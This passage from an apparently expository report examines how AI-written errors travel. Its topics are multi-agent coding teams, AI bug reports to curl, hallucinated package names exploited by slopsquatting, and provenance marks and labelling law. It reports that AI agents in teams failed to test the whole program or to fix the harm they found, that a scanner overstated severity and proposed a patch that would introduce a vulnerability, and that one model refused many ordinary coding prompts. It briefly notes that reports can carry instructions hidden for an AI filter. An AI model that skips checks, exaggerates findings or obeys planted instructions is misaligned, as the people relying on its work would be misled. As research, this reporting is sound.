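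Srinivasan and colleagues tried adding review, but no version consistently brought the teams back to the level of the single agent. They used a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They also tried telling the reviewers to test each change's effect on the whole system and to request changes over any safety concern.

The agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, found harm less often and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. On the sepsis task, the average gap across the models was 24 points. It shrank to 18 points once they accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, to 17 when they added whether any had found harm, and to four when they added whether any had tried to fix it. Testing explained about a quarter of the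 gap, and trying to fix the harm explained over half. These shares depend partly on the order in which the factors were added, and the link was weaker in the news task. Another model labelled the agents' behavior from their transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. That brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level with every model, and most of the news teams close to it. The experiment covered only Claude models, and no person took part. But a reviewer that comments on one pull request is in much the same position as the coders, since the fault may show up only when somebody runs the whole program. The two law firms in *Lacey* had a similar problem, because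 each believed the other had checked the citations.

### Bug reports to the curl project

People ask models to look for security flaws in software and submit the resulting reports to the project, just as they submit AI-written code. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. The people who maintain its code read the reports themselves, so most of the readers were human.

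From 2019, curl paid a bounty for each confirmed vulnerability. In December 2023, it received a report of a buffer overflow, a bug in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that he read the code three times without finding the overflow, then asked the reporter where it was. The replies contained more invented details, and he closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a model had written the replies but couldn't be sure. A false report that would take a moment to dismiss if it were badly written can take hours when it is written well.

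*Death by a thousand slops* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) reports that by July 2025, about 20% of submissions were AI slop, its term for worthless AI output, and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people looked at each report, typically for half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. Even with three people spending half an hour each, the team would have spent about 28 hours on the 19 other reports it received for every genuine vulnerability.

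The project tried asking bug reporters whether they had used AI, and banned anyone who sent slop. When Stenberg announced these rules in 2025, he said the project had not yet received a valid report made with AI help, according to OSnews. The question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI, and those he banned could open a new account the next day, LWN reports. In January 2026, seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours (ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*). In slides from about that time, Stenberg put slop at 30–70% of submissions and noted that the exact rate is hard to assess.

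The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. It had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, but the share of reports that proved genuine had dropped from above 15% to below 5%.

AI tools were already finding real flaws while the slop was at its worst. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 13 December 2025, two of that week's six reports were slop, but AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, scans with tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. The usefulness of a report depended heavily on which tool people used and whether they checked its output.

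The slop then almost disappeared. Nearly every report since March 2026 has involved AI, and most have been very good, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The confirmed share returned to about 15–16%, according to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*. Ending the bounty removed one motive for sending slop, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people from many other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend. Better models are probably a large part of the explanation.

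Good reports were harder on the maintainers than bad ones, because each genuine vulnerability needs a fix and a public notice. By May, reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025, more than one a day. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so that they could recover. Since 26 October they have asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, where others can help assess them.

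### Real bugs with the wrong label

The newer reports usually describe something real but often overstate how serious it is. When Mythos scanned curl in May 2026, it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three as documented behavior. In June, a security engineer spent a week reviewing curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues of varying severity, one of which the team was treating as a confirmed vulnerability (Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 12 June 2026).

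In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs and one was completely wrong. So 91% of the claims identified real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Part of the difference is because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

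The report that was completely wrong recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers noticed, but a reviewer that only compared the proposed patch with the report might have approved it, since the two presumably agreed, like the charity's code and its description.

The same scanner also helped find one of curl's worst flaws in years. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a bug that could, under very specific conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The report included a reproducer, a package anyone could run to trigger the flaw, and the curl team confirmed the bug within hours (daniel.haxx.se).

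Stenberg now asks for a reproducer with every report, along with a short opening paragraph written by a person. The paragraph is meant to show that the reporter understands the problem, but a chatbot could write that too, and a reproducer is harder to fake. Asking for a reproducer is similar to the court's order to produce a copy of *Marriage of Twigg*, because in both cases the person has to supply the thing itself instead of more text about it.

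Pull requests gave curl less trouble even in the worst months, because about 200 automated jobs test each one before a maintainer has to spend time on it. Two AI reviewers, GitHub's Copilot and Augment Code, also comment on the pull requests. Stenberg says the project would merge worse code without these reviewers, but he uses them alongside human reviewers.

### Sorting reports with AI

Bug-bounty platforms have begun to put a model between the reporter and the maintainers. HackerOne, which curl uses, introduced a service called Hai Triage in 2025. Its AI agents flag duplicates and likely noise, and human analysts check the results.

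The usefulness of an AI filter for bug reports depends on what people send. As a made-up example, suppose the filter passes 90% of genuine reports and stops 80% of the rest.

| Genuine share of 1,000 reports | Genuine reports passed | Others passed | Genuine reports lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (like curl in 2025) | 45 | 190 | 5 |
| 15% (like curl in spring 2026) | 135 | 170 | 15 |

In the first case, the filter saves the maintainers about three-quarters of their reading and misses five real vulnerabilities. In the second, it saves slightly less reading and misses three times as many. A platform that set its filter when it was receiving a lot of slop would need to test it again now.

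Reports sent to curl suggest that models are better at finding a bug than at deciding whether it is a vulnerability. A filter that ranked reports by severity might therefore repeat exaggeration by the model that wrote them. Grouping duplicates is easier, but two people who use the same model may submit the same false finding, and a filter that treated matching reports as confirmation would move it up the queue. A report can also contain instructions aimed at the filter, like those hidden in court filings.

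### Package names that don't exist

Programmers use packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Models sometimes invent package names. At first this does little harm, because the installation fails and the programmer sees an error.

But anyone with an email address can register an unused name. If an attacker uploads malicious code under the invented name, the next installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. A reviewer who then looks up the name finds a real package, so the obvious check no longer catches the error. The invented case *Twigg* didn't carry this risk, because nobody could have added it to volume 34 of the California reports.

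Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated a study by Spracklen and colleagues (2025). The earlier study collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models and found that invented names made up 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models and 21.7% of those mentioned by open-source models. Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Their rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one with public weights, had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the other four.

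The ranking depends on whether the rate is measured per package mentioned or per answer. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package but the lowest per answer, at 2.2%, partly because it refused or gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. These models are no longer the newest, and the study doesn't show how current ones compare.

It is hard to check whether a package name is invented. Churilov first reported 127 names that all five models had invented, then looked them up in the live registries and cut the list to 104. Of the original names, 26 came from correct code, because a package's name in the registry can differ from the name a program uses for it. For example, Python programs refer to `skimage`, but the package is called `scikit-image`. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of models that people run on their own computers, had a similar problem. Its software flagged 179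 of 823 package mentions as invented, but only half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI, so the true rate was about 11%.

The 104 shared names are an example of correlated errors. The five models come from four companies, so a reviewer from a different company than the author model might well have invented the same name and have no reason to question it. These names are also the most useful for attackers to register, since one malicious package could reach users of every model. In the earlier study, though, 81% of the invented names came from only one model.

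Only about 1% of the invented names were registered as real packages within six months. The rate was the same for names that Churilov had published by accident as for those that stayed private, so publishing the list doesn't seem to have helped attackers. But at least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously belonged to malware that the registries removed, and somebody registered a malicious package under one more after the tests.

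### How one invented name reached 237 projects

The package name `react-codeshift` shows how far such an error can travel. A model apparently created it by merging the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. It first appeared in a batch of 47 AI-written "agent skills", text files that tell AI coding agents how to do particular jobs. According to the security company Aikido, nobody seems to have tested the instructions before publishing them.

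Other programmers copied the files into their own projects, adapted them and translated them into Japanese. By 14 January 2026, when Aikido's Charlie Eriksen registered the name to keep it from attackers, 237 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub referred to it. Eriksen's package was empty, yet people's AI agents began trying to install it, as he describes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. The instructions used npx, a command that downloads a package and immediately runs it, so if an attacker had registered the name first, the agents would have run the attacker's code.

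Unlike the invented court cases, this error passed through people to other AI systems. A model wrote the package name, programmers passed it on, and AI agents acted on it. Nobody knows how many agents acted on it, because automated mirrors and security scanners also download new packages.

In an earlier case, the researcher Bar Lanyado also uploaded an empty package, under an invented Python package name, and recorded more than 30,000 downloads in three months. DZone reports that the Chinese technology company Alibaba had pasted the false installation command into the instructions for one of its public projects. Some of the downloads were probably automated too, but a large company's instructions are more convincing than a chatbot's answer.

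A reviewer can still catch an invented package name that someone has since registered by checking when the package was registered, as well as whether it exists. Churilov used the dates to separate real packages from inventions that were registered later. A package newer than the instructions recommending it deserves suspicion, and `react-codeshift` would have failed that test in all 237 projects.

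## Labels that show a model wrote the text

A reviewer can learn something from a package's registration date that its name doesn't show. A provenance mark can likewise give readers information that isn't in the text itself. In the tenant's case, a useful mark would show that a chatbot wrote the sentence about notice, that it took the figure from a particular clause of her lease, and that nobody checked it. Hospitals, software projects, AI companies and courts have ways of marking AI's part in a document. Most of their marks show that AI was involved, but fewer show where a claim came from or who checked it.

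### A field in the health record

Hospital systems exchange records in FHIR, a format that divides a record into items such as a test result or a care plan. *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide from the format's developer, HL7, describes two ways to mark items that AI helped produce.

The simpler way is to add a tag called AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". Software can attach it to a whole item or to one field, such as the diagnosis in a report otherwise written by a doctor. Any system that handles FHIR can read the tag, but a doctor will see it only if the hospital's software displays it. The tag doesn't show which model produced the text, what input the model received or whether a clinician reviewed the result.

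A provenance record, a separate item that points to the marked one, can hold more detail than the tag. It can list an AI system as the author and a person as the verifier, and link to the prompt and documents the AI received. For the woman with the cough, it could list the scribe as the author of "possible asthma", the doctor as the verifier and the recording of the appointment as the source. The chatbot that first suggested asthma would be missing unless somebody had entered it. HL7 warns that the most detailed records are very verbose and may not be justified after a model's initial use, so many hospitals may use only the tag.

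In one of HL7's examples, an AI system reads a PDF of a patient's blood sugar test and turns it into FHIR items. All the items get the tag because the AI created them, even though a laboratory measured the result. HL7's *Provenance AI Generated Lab Results* labels the activity "AI Generated Lab Results from PDF", which a hurried reader could take to mean that the AI made up the numbers. If a patient uploaded a chatbot's summary as a PDF, the items taken from it would get the same tag as the laboratory's result.

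### A line in the code's history

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, record AI help in the message that accompanies each change. According to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, they should add the line `Assisted-by: LLM`, followed by the names of any specialised analysis tools. Another line, `Signed-off-by`, names the person who takes full responsibility for the change and for reviewing any AI-written code. AI tools may not add that line. Anyone with access to the code's history, including an AI reviewer, can read both lines.

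Until July 2026, contributors also had to name the AI tool and the version of its model. Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, argued that this gave software companies "free advertising" while adding little useful information (Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*). A project could use the name to choose a model from another company to review the code. But models from the same company share only slightly more errors than models from different companies do, so the project loses little by dropping the requirement.

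Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested that the label instead record what the model did, for example `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. This would be more useful to a reviewer. In the charity's pull request, it would show that the model had written both the code and the test, so a passing test would be weak evidence that the code was right.

Kernel developers disagree about whether a patch needs a line disclosing that a model was used. Layton (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed dropping the requirement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected that he wants a "signal" that someone used a model so that he can take it into account when reviewing the patch, and said the line already helps with many patches. At least one maintainer removes the line before accepting a patch. That is defensible if, as Jakub Kicinski argued in an earlier debate that LWN covered, the information matters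 only during review. But anyone who later copies the code from the kernel's history won't find the line.

The kernel's instructions also require AI tools to state explicitly when they couldn't build or test a fix. A later reviewer can act on "not tested" more easily than on "assisted by a model".

### A watermark in the choice of words

A language model picks each token at random, favoring likelier ones. SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, slightly shifts that choice. In a simplified version, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every possible next token. The model draws two candidates from its usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or either one if they tie. The resulting text reads normally, but more of its tokens score 1 than would by chance. The real system repeats this comparison over many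 rounds for each token.

To test a passage, someone with the key works out each token's score again and counts the 1s. In unmarked text, about half the tokens should score 1. The test compares the excess with the usual amount of chance variation, where n is the number of tokens:

z = (number of 1s − n ÷ 2) ÷ (√n ÷ 2)

If 70 of the 100 tokens in a passage score 1, then z = (70 − 50) ÷ 5 = 4. Only about one in 25,000 unmarked passages would score that high. The table uses the same invented rate for edited text, so 70% of the intact tokens score 1, compared with 50% of the new ones.

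| Passage | Tokens | 1s | z | Unmarked passages scoring this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's text, unchanged | 100 | 70 | 4.0 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 40 of its tokens and 60 of the courier's | 100 | 58 | 1.6 | 1 in 15 |
| Reworded, with a quarter of the tokens intact | 100 | 55 | 1.0 | 1 in 5 |
| Reworded in the same way, but longer | 1,600 | 880 | 4.0 | 1 in 28,000 |

A mark can still be detected in heavily edited text if the text is long enough, but the sentence that matters is often short. "The notice period is 30 days" has about seven tokens. Even if all seven scored 1, the same would happen by chance in one in 128 unmarked sentences of that length, so a charity that tested thousands of sentences would get many false alarms.

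The watermark also depends on the model having a choice of words. When the next token is almost certain to be "30", both candidates will usually be "30", so the key can't affect which token is picked. If the tenant corrected the figure to 60, the score for the whole summary would hardly change. The test can therefore show that a company's model probably wrote much of a passage, but not which claims came from the lease or whether anyone checked them.

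### A signed record attached to a file

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, stores a file's history in a signed record. The software that makes the file computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and puts it in the record with details such as the tool and the time. It then signs the record with a private key. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature and compute the hash again, and if someone has changed the file, the new hash won't match the recorded one.

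TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that tampering with the record is detectable, but people can still remove it. A more durable version adds an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, which software can use to find a copy of the record stored elsewhere.

A valid signature shows which software produced a file and that the file hasn't changed since. A PDF that gives the wrong notice period can still have a valid signature. If the tenant copies one paragraph from the PDF into the charity's form, the record of which software produced it stays in the PDF.

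### A statement signed by the person who files the text

In May 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring everyone who appeared before him to submit a certificate. It had to state either that no AI would draft any part of their filings or that a person would check any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. The court and the other side could both read the certificate.

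This recorded something about checking, which a watermark can't do. But lawyers had to file it when they first appeared in the case, often before they had written the brief, so it was only a promise to check. The verification that Florida now requires in each filing is closer to evidence of a check, since it covers particular citations. Neither would have shown which of the two firms in *Lacey* had checked what.

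A new California law may discourage lawyers from labelling AI-written text. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that the law bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. Depending on how courts interpret the ban, a lawyer who discloses that a chatbot drafted a brief could be admitting to a breach.

### Which marks survive a handover

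Only the table's entry for a watermark after rewriting is based on an experiment. The other entries are inferences from where each mark is stored.

| Mark | Copy and paste | Retyping | Reading aloud | Screenshot | Rewriting by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-record tag | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost unless visible on screen | Lost unless the software adds a new tag |
| `Assisted-by` line | Lost unless the person copies the message too | Lost unless retyped too | Lost unless read out | Lost unless in the picture | Lost unless the model keeps it |
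| Watermark | Survives in long passages | Survives if word for word | Survives only in a word-for-word transcript | Survives if software reads the text accurately | Weakened, but detectable in long passages |
| Signed file record | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Signed statement | Lost unless the person copies it too | Lost unless retyped too | Lost unless read out | Lost unless in the picture | Lost unless the model keeps it |

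In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested a watermark similar to SynthID-Text and could still detect it after people or other models had reworded the text. When people had reworded it heavily, detection required about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words, at a threshold that allowed one false alarm in 100,000. Most people would paste far less than that into a charity's form.

For the woman with the cough, every mark in the chatbot's text would be lost at the appointment, because the scribe turns her words into a new note. The scribe's developer may then add a watermark, but it would identify the scribe's model, not her chatbot. Conversely, if a patient writes an accurate account of his illness and asks a chatbot to rewrite it, the result may contain a watermark even though every fact came from him.

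### What the receiving system does with a mark

A label usually has no effect on the model that receives the text. A model can't detect a watermark without the key, and software that extracts the words from a PDF may leave behind the signed record of the text's origin. For a label to have an effect, the charity's developers would have to run a detector on each message, put the result in the model's prompt and tell the model what to do about it. They would also need a detector for every company whose chatbot a tenant might have used, unless the companies agreed on a shared one.

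An instruction such as "a chatbot wrote this, so be careful" does little by itself, because the tool still doesn't have the lease. The tool could ask the tenant for the relevant page, which would help, but it could also just add "according to the client" to the letter, which wouldn't. Ye and colleagues also found that models judge who is speaking more by style than by label, so a label may have little effect on a text in polished legal prose.

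A label that included an error rate might work better. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* adjusted its checking to the error rate in its prompt. But a watermark doesn't include an error rate, and a developer who supplied an error rate would have to measure it for the specific task and keep it up to date.

### Whether readers check labelled text more carefully

The most relevant experiment on professionals suggests that a label can change their opinion of a text without making them better at finding its errors. In 2021, Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, while physicians with less experience reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice made the physicians'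 diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had.

The physicians in that experiment knew they were reading advice, and they had the X-ray in front of them. A caseworker who has a tenant's summary but no lease has less to check the summary against, so a label seems even less likely to help her find the wrong figure. It might prompt her to ask for the lease, but the experiment can't show how often a professional would do that, because the physicians had no option to ask for more information.

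Other readers also discount labelled text, whether or not it is sound. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2024 that people rated news headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI. The label lowered ratings for both true and false headlines, even when a human had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times as large an effect.

Models may also agree less with text labelled as AI-written. In 2025, Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four language models rate their agreement with statements, changing only the stated author. Most models agreed slightly less when told that another AI had written the statement. The statements expressed opinions on contested topics, so the result may not apply to factual details such as a notice period or a dose.

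These experiments measured ratings and diagnoses. Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI model catches more errors in the same text when a label shows that another model wrote it. Until someone does, a hospital or court that adds labels can't assume that its AI tools will check the labelled text more carefully.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide generative AI to put detectable, machine-readable marks on its output. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, reported the day before that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to mark everything they produce.

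The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require marks on only some of the text a model writes. Summaries need them, as do rewrites that change the style, structure and meaning of a text. Translations, transcripts, grammar corrections and very short outputs are exempt. Source code is also exempt, along with comments that form an integral part of it, so the volunteer's `end_date` function and its false description would need no mark. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act.

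If the tenant lived in the EU, her chatbot's provider would have to mark the summary of her lease. She would have no duty to keep the mark or to mention the chatbot, because the Act's duties for users don't cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. The same would presumably apply to a patient who takes a summary to her doctor.

Professional users must visibly label AI-written text only when they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, they can omit the label if a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. Private correspondence doesn't count as publication, so the charity could send its letter to the landlord without a visible label. The Commission encourages platforms and other professionals who pass on marked text to keep the marks, but doesn't require them to.

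The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for Article 50 on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with Article 50, and breaching it can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

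For a PDF, the code requires both a signed record and a watermark. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that free-form text needs only a watermark because it has nowhere to store a record, and that text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs neither. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the marks must withstand common changes such as paraphrasing. That will be hard for a paragraph of 250 tokens, judging by the 800 tokens Kirchenbauer and colleagues needed to detect a watermark after heavy rewording.

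The code also requires free detection tools, and companies have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. A clinic or charity should then not have to test each message with every company's detector in turn. But PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, reports that the code restricts less reliable methods, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. If so, many people who receive carried text, such as the charity's caseworker with the tenant's message, might be unable to check it for a watermark. The restriction is understandable, since a false alarm could lead to an unfair accusation.

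Companies are still at an early stage of marking AI text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse. The December deadline passed three days ago, so it is too soon to know how many marks reach a second reader.

### What California requires

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but its duties cover only images, video and audio because legislators removed the word "text" from the substantive provisions, as LexBlog notes. Providers must include in those formats a hidden disclosure of the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, according to ETO AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024).

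The state rewrote the law within weeks. SB 1000, which became law and took effect on 30 September, removed the threshold that had limited the law to systems with more than a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). None of the main changes TechInformed listed while the bill was pending would have extended the duties to text.

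California's labeling law doesn't appear to apply to a Californian who pastes a chatbot's answer into a form, because it places duties on companies and doesn't cover text. Large online platforms will have duties from January 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices from January 2028, but neither change affects someone who takes a chatbot's paragraph to a lawyer.

### Marks that go missing

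People can easily remove most of these marks, and someone who wants to hide a chatbot's role can ask another model to rewrite the text. This is a serious objection to using marks against fraud, but it matters less for honest mistakes, because the tenant has no reason to hide the chatbot. If she pastes several paragraphs unchanged, a watermark can survive. The greater problem in her case is that she may lose the mark by accident, such as by retyping one sentence from memory.

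Some people have a reason to hide their AI use. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported in 2025 that across 13 experiments, disclosing AI use reduced people's trust in the person who disclosed it, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Curl's bug reporters soon stopped admitting to AI use. But Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. If detectors became common and reliable, disclosing AI use might therefore become safer than hiding it.

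A project can also make it easier for people to be honest about using AI. The Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted patches, so contributors can use the `Assisted-by` line without expecting an automatic rejection. The charity could ask every client where each date and figure came from, without mentioning AI. A tenant could then give a useful answer, such as "from a chatbot's summary", without seeming to admit wrongdoing.

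Lost marks also affect how people read unmarked text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the charity gets 1,000 messages, chatbots wrote 400 of them, and half of those 400 have lost their mark. That leaves 200 marked messages and 800 unmarked ones. If 10% of each group contains a material error, 20 of the messages with errors are marked and 80 are unmarked. A caseworker who checked unmarked messages less carefully would be less careful with the group that contains most of the errors. Software can reduce this risk by displaying "origin unknown" instead of leaving the space blank, though she may learn to ignore that label.

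### Authorship and accuracy

Even perfect marks wouldn't help much in that example. The charity would have 40 errors in 400 marked messages and 60 in 600 unmarked ones. Both rates are 10%, so the charity couldn't use the mark to tell which messages were likelier to be wrong. In Liu and colleagues' tests on hospital records, AI wording alone did no measurable harm.

A mark becomes useful when marked and unmarked messages have different error rates. If 20% of the chatbots' messages were wrong and only 5% of the others, a charity with time to check 400 messages could choose the marked ones, which would include 80 of the 110 errors. A random 400 would include about 44. But the unmarked messages could have the higher error rate, since a tenant who reads a thirty-page lease by herself may well make more mistakes than a good chatbot. A charity would have to measure both rates on its own messages,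 and measure them again as the models changed.

A label showing that a model wrote a text is useful even though it doesn't show whether the text's claims are true. It can explain a strange error after the fact, help researchers keep AI text out of training data, and alert a reviewer that two matching reports may come from the same model.

### Linking each claim to its source

Citing the source of each claim would address accuracy more directly than a watermark, which applies equally to correct and incorrect sentences. For the tenant, the chatbot could write "Notice period: 30 days", followed by the clause number and the exact words it relied on, such as "The Landlord shall complete repairs within 30 days". The caseworker would see that the clause is about repairs, even without the lease.

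The quotation is essential because a clause number alone gives the reader nothing to compare the claim with. If the charity also has the lease, a simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear in it. But the wrong notice period would pass that test, because the quoted words about repairs are in the lease. A person or a model still has to judge whether the quoted words support the claim.

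The link is ordinary text, so it can survive pasting, printing and a screenshot, and a model can read it without a key. If the tenant left it out, the charity's tool would find a notice period with no source and could request one, whether a person or a model wrote the sentence. A missing watermark would not prompt this request. A second model might also shorten or alter the quotation, so the receiving system should compare it with the original document after each handover.

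HL7's provenance record can already link a single field to the documents an AI received, and the Linux kernel's `Fixes` line links a repair to the earlier change that caused the bug. Readers can use either one without relying on a general impression of who wrote the text.

Text with links to its sources can still be wrong. A chatbot can invent a quotation, as happened in the court filings, and a real source can be wrong, as the family court's order about the dog was. A link also can't reveal an omission. The chatbot could have cited an accurate medical guideline when it suggested asthma and still been wrong, because the woman never mentioned ramipril.

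Checking every link in a long document would take time, but the caseworker could start with the claims her decision depends on. In the letter to the landlord, those are the notice period and its start date. The moving date needs a different kind of link, to the notice period and the calculation. If the caseworker later corrected the 30-day notice period, the software could use that link to find the moving date and flag it for correction too.
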